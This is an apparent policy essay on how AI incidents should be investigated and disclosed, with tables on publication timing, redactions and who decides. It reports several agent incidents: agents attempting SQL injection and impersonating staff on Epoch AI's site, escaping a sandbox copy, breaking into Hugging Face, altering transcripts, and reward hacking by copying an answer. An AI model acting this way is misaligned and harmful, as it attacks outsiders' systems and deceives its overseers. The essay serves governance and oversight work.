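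Political interference is harder to prevent. A president who controlled a board could direct it to investigate companies he disliked, or keep it from investigating the government's own mistakes. Markey's fixed terms and limit on party membership would make interference harder than it was in January 2025, but they might not be enough. In May 2025 the White House removed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, although the NTSB is independent by law. Hamin and colleagues suggest publishing the criteria for choosing cases. A president could still dismiss the members, but the public could see when the board hadn't investigated an incident that met the criteria.

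A board might also be too slow. The Microsoft report came out nearly eight months after the review was announced, which is a long time in AI. But a quick report can come out before important facts are known. Four months after the quick Log4j report, CISA acknowledged that hackers had used the flaw to get into a federal agency. A board could publish urgent warnings first and the full causes later, as the NTSB does, but it would then have to correct its early mistakes openly.

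Developers already complain about the number of authorities they answer to, and a board would add another. State attorneys general, EU officials and the White House task force have all asked for information about the 2026 incidents. Duplicate notices should be manageable, because California and New York can both accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule in place of their own. Investigations would overlap less than they appear to, because attorneys general investigate to enforce the law and the EU's code leaves the analysis of causes to the developer. None of these authorities has the job of independently finding out why a model misbehaved and telling the public.

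The last objection is that a board, too, could keep findings from the public. It would hold sensitive material from several companies, so it would have good reasons to keep some of it confidential and would be tempted to withhold more. The DHS text lets a cabinet secretary publish only part of a report without explaining the omissions. Congress could fix this by copying New York's rule for safety frameworks and requiring the board to describe what it removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version.

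## Which findings should be published, when, and who should decide?

An investigation board would have to decide, item by item, what to publish. Developers that investigate themselves already face that decision. No law or published proposal gives a complete rule for making it, but several give partial rules, and precedents from aviation, hospitals and software security suggest how to fill the gaps.

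### What the published proposals ask for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face, METR published a proposal on how outsiders could investigate AI agents that act against people's intentions. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

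Some of METR's questions are about what the agent did: which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards running. METR also asks how the models' reasoning changed along the way, whether they tried to deceive people or collude with each other, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It wants investigators to find the causes too, by asking whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly, and to judge whether the developer's planned fix would reliably deal with it.

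METR thinks that to answer these questions, investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough investigations would also test how the behaviour changes when developers leave out part of the training data. METR's agreement with OpenAI, reached the day after the proposal, provided transcripts and interviews but no access to the main model, and it covered almost none of the questions about causes.

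Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, proposed three standards of its own after agents attacked its website. In October 2026 the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Neely (2026) recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* how the agents searched Epoch AI's live site for answers that didn't exist. They tried an SQL injection (inserting database commands into a web request) and impersonated Epoch AI's staff by name. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the real one. They reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

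Epoch AI's minimum standards for firms that test AI are informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it, and full reporting afterwards. Consent and monitoring would prevent many incidents, but only reporting concerns publication. A full report still has to leave out some details, such as any stolen passwords in the transcript. But Trajectory was admirably frank in its own account, disclosing, for example, that oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave.

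Researchers on incident governance still debate what reports are for. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how much a developer should have to explain at each stage. Under the European Commission's template, the first report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and definitive root causes are left to the final report. Under the OECD's framework, reports include detailed causes from the start. The forum post *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes an alert for any near miss that reveals a poorly controlled risk relevant to other developers.

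### Five tests

| Test | What follows | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: did the incident harm or expose outsiders? | If so, tell them promptly, then tell the public | Reporting laws, extended from harm to exposure |
| Recurrence: could the same cause arise at other developers? | If so, share the cause and the remedy, even after a near miss | GovAI and *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* |
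| Misuse: would this item give readers a usable means of harm? | If so, restrict that item | *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* and software-security practice |
| Protected evidence: did the investigators get it only because they could protect it? | If so, publish the conclusion and keep the source confidential | Inferred from aviation and hospital law |
| Outside check: can anyone outside the company check the account? | If not, give the evidence to an outsider who can | METR's proposal |

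The proposals support four of these tests in some form. The protected-evidence test, the order of priority, most of the time limits and the way the tests fit together are inferences from older safety systems.

Exposure should count as well as harm because people need to protect themselves before they know whether they have lost anything. The failed attack on Epoch AI's site did no known damage, but Epoch AI still had good reason to check its records in case another attempt had succeeded.

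A recurring failure is easiest to recognise when developers share a supplier. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces a series of public disclosures by the firm's customers to one faulty test scenario. Shared training methods can matter just as much. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that during one OpenAI training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their tools failed, and some received rewards for it. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got full credit. Any developer that rewards agents for finishing tasks could mistakenly reward the same behaviour.

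The misuse test applies to each item separately, so one dangerous paragraph doesn't justify withholding a whole report. To be withheld, an item must also add something to what an attacker could already find.

Protection for evidence should cover an engineer's candid interview after an incident but never the messages staff sent during it. American law similarly protects hospital analyses but not medical records.

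An outside check requires a source that the developer doesn't control. Transcripts alone may not be enough, because agents can alter them, as some did in the Hugging Face case. Sometimes the victim can provide a second source. According to Neely, the Trajectory and Epoch AI reports were frank because each organisation was certain that the other would publish.

Outsiders can occasionally check for incidents without anyone's cooperation. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, searched public records from a web security service and found about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents. They found good evidence of agent activity from 6 March, at least two months before any previously reported incident. They also found three attempts to hack public data providers. They linked at least some of the activity to agents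 that others had attributed to OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, described the attacks as previously undisclosed. This kind of check can find events, but public records don't show what the agents were reasoning or why they had learned to behave that way.

### The decision table

These defaults apply to incidents that harmed or exposed outsiders. Deadlines run from when the developer has good reason to think its system was involved. "The regulator" means whichever authority receives incident reports.

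| Item | Default audience | Release time | Reason for an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Affected parties and the regulator, then the public | 72 hours privately, 7 days publicly | A detail would lead attackers to an unrepaired flaw |
| Affected parties | Each party hears about its own exposure; the public gets the number and type | 72 hours privately, 7 days publicly | The developer can't reach someone, so the public notice needs enough detail for them to recognise the event |
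| Causes | The public | Provisional account in 30 days, final account in 90 | A passage would enable harm or reveal protected testimony |
| Remedies | The public, with proof of completion for the regulator | With the causes, then an update after six months | The description would help someone get round a safeguard still in use |
| Raw transcripts | Outside investigators in full; the public gets a redacted selection | Investigators on request, the public with the final account | The public selection would expose personal data, passwords or a victim's property |
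| Exploit details | The maker of the flawed software and anyone who must defend against the attack | 24 hours privately; publicly 30 days after a fix, or after 90 days without one | The danger would outlast any fix, as with instructions for a weapon |
| Names | The public learns the developer, model and contractors; victims decide about their own names; staff appear by job | With the first public notice | A job title would identify a witness who needs protection |

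The release times are judgements, and nobody has tested them as a set. The 72 hours comes from New York's law, the 30 days for a provisional account from aviation, and the public deadlines for exploit details from Project Zero. Anthropic's July account suggests that seven days is demanding but possible. Ninety days for a final account is a guess at what a competent developer can manage.

Using job titles instead of names protects people less in small organisations. Trajectory's sentence about medical leave may have revealed to everyone who knows the firm which manager was ill. Writing that nobody was covering for an absent manager would probably have made the same point.

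If the cause of a near miss could recur elsewhere, the developer should send a de-identified warning to other developers and evaluators within seven days, and the public should get the lesson in a periodic summary. If the cause is specific to one company and put nobody at risk, the company can keep the findings confidential. For example, others would probably learn nothing from an engineer mistyping a setting in a program that no other company uses. The developer should still log the event so that a regulator can check whether it was as harmless as the company thought.

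### Corrections and expiry dates

Staged publication lets a developer warn people before it understands the causes. The first notice should give the dates, the models, the type of system affected, whether the danger has ended, who is investigating, and when the next update will come. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) pointed out that eight days after Hugging Face announced the attack, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given its exact date, which other companies could have used to search their own records.

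Causes need more time because the same action can have very different explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models, argues that a bad action isn't enough to establish misalignment, and that researchers who look into worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Anthropic's investigation went the other way, from a fairly benign explanation to a worrying one, so a developer shouldn't assume that either kind will hold up. Sidhu and colleagues mention a proposal to mark the dates in a report as known, estimated or unknown. Similar labels would work well for causes.

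Developers should also date their corrections and leave the original text available. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach lists several changes companies made to their early accounts and doesn't consider them a failure of public reporting. But changing a claim silently would be one, because readers could no longer tell what the company had known at the time.

When one of its own tests went wrong, the UK AI Security Institute published a short account, *Unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*, and a separate technical report. This format serves different readers well. An AI developer could release the short version first and finish the technical one later.

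Every passage a developer withholds should have a stated reason and an expiry date. The passage becomes public on that date unless an outside reviewer extends the secrecy and explains why. Ninety days is a sensible starting point for an unrepaired flaw, and a year for commercial information that might help competitors. Each year, a reviewer could check information that enables mass harm, without any expectation of releasing it.

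Confidentiality for protected testimony and victims' names shouldn't expire automatically. An engineer who expects colleagues to read their interview in two years has almost as much reason to hold back as one who expects them to read it next week. The conclusions drawn from that interview should still be published on time.

### When the tests conflict

Investigators can avoid most conflicts between publication and confidentiality by dividing a record into parts and deciding who should see each part. For example, a transcript of a break-in by an AI agent might contain the agent's reasons, the commands it used and a customer's address. Investigators can publish the reasons, give the commands only to the people defending the system, and share the address only with those who need it.

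If the item can't be split, a few priorities settle most cases:

- Danger to people outweighs the public's interest in a detail, but it never justifies keeping that detail from someone who needs it for protection.
- A promise to a witness outweighs publication of the testimony. If the testimony reveals an immediate danger, investigators should disclose the danger and, where possible, leave out who told them.
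- The need to prevent a repeat outweighs commercial secrecy when other developers can't understand the cause without the secret.
- When a danger or a promise rules out a public check, a reviewer bound by the same confidentiality should see the evidence.

The commercial rule will be the least popular with developers. It would usually be enough for OpenAI to describe how its training rewarded agents for misusing their surroundings, without revealing its whole training method. But if an explanation is too vague for another developer to act on, the company hasn't shared the cause. The NTSB can already publish a trade secret in that situation.

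### An agent breaks into another company

OpenAI would have met most of the deadlines for the Hugging Face attack. It told Hugging Face as soon as it made the connection, told the public the next day, and published causes and remedies well within 90 days.

The content of OpenAI's published account would still not meet the table's standards. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue was part of the cause, so OpenAI should publish the role of the person who made it and what they understood at the time. Interviews about the decision could stay confidential. OpenAI should also publish the exact prompt given to the agents, unless it can explain how the prompt would help an attacker.

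OpenAI could still object to publishing a particular excerpt from the agents' reasoning, but someone else would rule on the objection, and any approved redaction would expire after a year. METR would also have had access to the research model.

The warnings before the attack would have needed separate decisions. If the agents that OpenAI staff saw on the internet in May had attacked or got into someone's systems, the 72-hour deadline for telling the victim would have started then. If they had touched nothing important, OpenAI would still have had to warn other developers about the message board.

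### A near miss with no outside effect

If Anthropic had found the open internet connection in Irregular's test before any model used it, nobody outside would have been exposed, so the public wouldn't have needed a notice within a week. But other developers were also running the scenario that contained the fault, and Anthropic couldn't have fixed it for them.

Anthropic should tell Irregular within 72 hours, and Irregular should immediately tell every customer using the scenario. A wider warning to other developers and evaluators could leave out both companies' names and would still give engineers enough to act on. It could say, "A test described to the model as offline had a working internet connection. Check every route out of the test environment before you start."

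In the real case, Irregular delayed its report until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, which it described as respect for their processes. It had fixed the fault before the first disclosure, so the wait probably put nobody in danger. But courtesy to customers isn't a good enough reason to withhold the cause of a failure. Readers of the separate disclosures had to wait for Irregular to tell them that all of them involved the same fault.

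Developers already have a possible channel for private warnings. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A badly configured test might count as an exploitable flaw, but the agreement focuses narrowly on national security and public safety, and it's unclear how much the companies use it. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) emphasises getting actionable information to the right people in time. For near misses, those people have to include the firms that build the tests.

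Readers can't check an anonymous warning, but the regulator could do it for them by learning the company's name and examining a sample of the original records. Other developers can test their own systems for the fault without knowing who had it first.

### An incident exposes an unrepaired flaw

On 5 July OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken control of an internal service through a flaw in JFrog's software, and it told JFrog the next day. That fits the 24-hour rule for exploit details. If JFrog had needed two months to produce a fix, other companies using the software would have been at risk throughout, and a careless public notice would have increased the risk.

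OpenAI could still have disclosed within a week that agents had taken over an internal service through a previously unknown flaw and that agents in separate tests had cooperated. It should have left out JFrog's name and the type of service, because either could have helped an attacker find the flaw. Meanwhile, JFrog would have decided how to warn its customers. OpenAI would have published the full details 30 days after the fix.

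If JFrog had produced no fix within 90 days, OpenAI should have named the product and described any way to reduce the risk. A shorter deadline could be justified here, because another company's agents might soon find the same flaw.

Even on this timetable, the public notice wouldn't have been due until 12 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had begun. A private warning on 8 July might have helped other developers look for similar behaviour, but it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's own agents, because OpenAI had already restarted its tests.

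### Who should decide on redactions?

| Decision-maker | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows its systems and can act within hours | Gains from hiding its mistakes | Send private warnings and propose redactions |
| Invited evaluator | Understands models and can disclose how much the company cut | Needs the company's goodwill for future access | Challenge redactions and describe them to readers |
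| Regulator | Can have legal powers and a duty to the public | May lack expertise, and can frighten witnesses if it also imposes penalties | Settle disputes until a board exists |
| Independent board | Can have legal powers without the job of punishing anyone | Doesn't yet exist, and would face political pressure | Make the final decision |

The developer shouldn't have the final say on publication, because it has the most to hide. Everyone else still needs to hear its argument for withholding a passage, since it's usually the only party that can explain why the passage is dangerous.

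An invited evaluator can be an improvement, depending on the contract. Anthropic had a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. For its multi-company risk report, by contrast, METR let the companies decide which non-public evidence it could disclose but gave them no editorial control. That arrangement is better because a company can protect its secrets without rewriting the conclusions. It still leaves readers with conclusions they can't test, which is the problem Cotra warned about.

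More than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of AI evaluators. It asks developers to accept evaluators with full editorial control and covers investigations of incidents that cause serious real-world harm. Under its conditions, developers may not own the evaluators or make payment depend on the findings, and evaluators must disclose their access and terms. The letter also calls for several evaluators at each company, who should disclose where they disagree. That would make it harder for a developer to rely on one friendly reviewer.

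These conditions can't remove every source of pressure. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the Forum's more detailed guidelines because their employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that they can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluator's current work. METR's admission about how it drafted the OpenAI report supports this concern. METR has raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need fees from developers, but donors can't give it access to OpenAI's transcripts.

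As a partial solution, a regulator rather than the developer could choose the evaluator from an approved list after each serious incident. An evaluator's chance of future work then wouldn't depend on pleasing the last company. Evaluators would also have to protect the confidential material they received. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of theft is another reason for investigators to read the most dangerous material at the developer's premises.

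A public body would be better placed to rule against a developer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written after the Hugging Face attack, argued for better information-sharing requirements. Arnold and Llerena have also called for a federal investigator, who could compel documents and testimony and work with evaluators such as METR, as Common Dreams reported.

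Until such a body exists, the most workable arrangement is for the developer to propose redactions, an outside evaluator to challenge them, and a regulator to settle disputes. Where no regulator has that power, the evaluator should at least be free to publish a redaction statement and describe what it wasn't allowed to examine. Private warnings to people in danger shouldn't have to wait for these steps.

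### Would readers drown in minor events?

Developers should publish one report for each cause, rather than one for each event, and list the events that it explains. For example, the public needed only one report to explain the 20 visa applications from Anthropic's model.

Investigators can rank the rest. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its permissions and how much it tried to hide this. An agent that uses a forbidden tool and admits it would rank below one that does the same and deletes the evidence. AI can do some of the sorting, but people should check it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a sensible way to do this. Reviewers classified incidents independently, agreed on the right labels, and then used those labels to test seven models.

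Small events still need counting, because a harm that looks trivial in one report can be serious when it happens thousands of times. Regular totals for each cause would reveal this without anyone having to read thousands of accounts.

### Would companies redefine incidents?

Some companies would probably try to count several incidents as one. Irregular says its customers' disclosures weren't "materially separate incidents", which is fair only if you count causes rather than victims. How to count repeated failures is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues. A report for each cause should therefore list every affected party by name or number, so that grouping the events doesn't hide any of them.

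The duty to report should also depend on facts that others can observe, such as whether an agent entered a system without permission, and not on whether the company calls the behaviour misaligned. Anthropic first described its break-ins as closer to an operational failure, but that label wouldn't have affected its duty to tell the victims. Developers should keep a log of the events they decided not to report, and a regulator should inspect a random sample.

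Outside researchers would catch some evasions. In August, a commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that no independent institution would have discovered OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents if the companies had stayed silent. Cable and colleagues' discoveries the next month suggest this was a little too pessimistic, though the researchers could find only activity that had left public traces.

Harsh penalties could lead to more evasion. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes Laseter's warning that companies might hide vulnerabilities if reporting them automatically led to punishment. Companies should be fined for hiding a reportable event, but not merely for reporting one.

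### Could small developers comply?

Small organisations could manage the basic duties of telling a victim, keeping the records and publishing a short explanation, which take little work compared with running the tests. Trajectory is a small organisation, and it still wrote a detailed account of its own failures.

An independent investigation is much more expensive, and a bill like the one for METR's AI credits in the OpenAI case could ruin a start-up. Only the most serious incidents should require an independent investigation, and a public body or an industry fund should pay for it when the developer can't.

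Lawmakers often exempt small companies to protect them. California's SB 53 applies only to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, and it sets stricter duties for larger companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). This threshold is reasonable for expensive safety plans but poor for incident notices, because a firm that only tests other companies' models can also let an agent loose on someone's website. Small firms could have longer to finish the final account, but they should get no extra time to tell victims, who need to change their passwords just as quickly regardless of who ran the agent.
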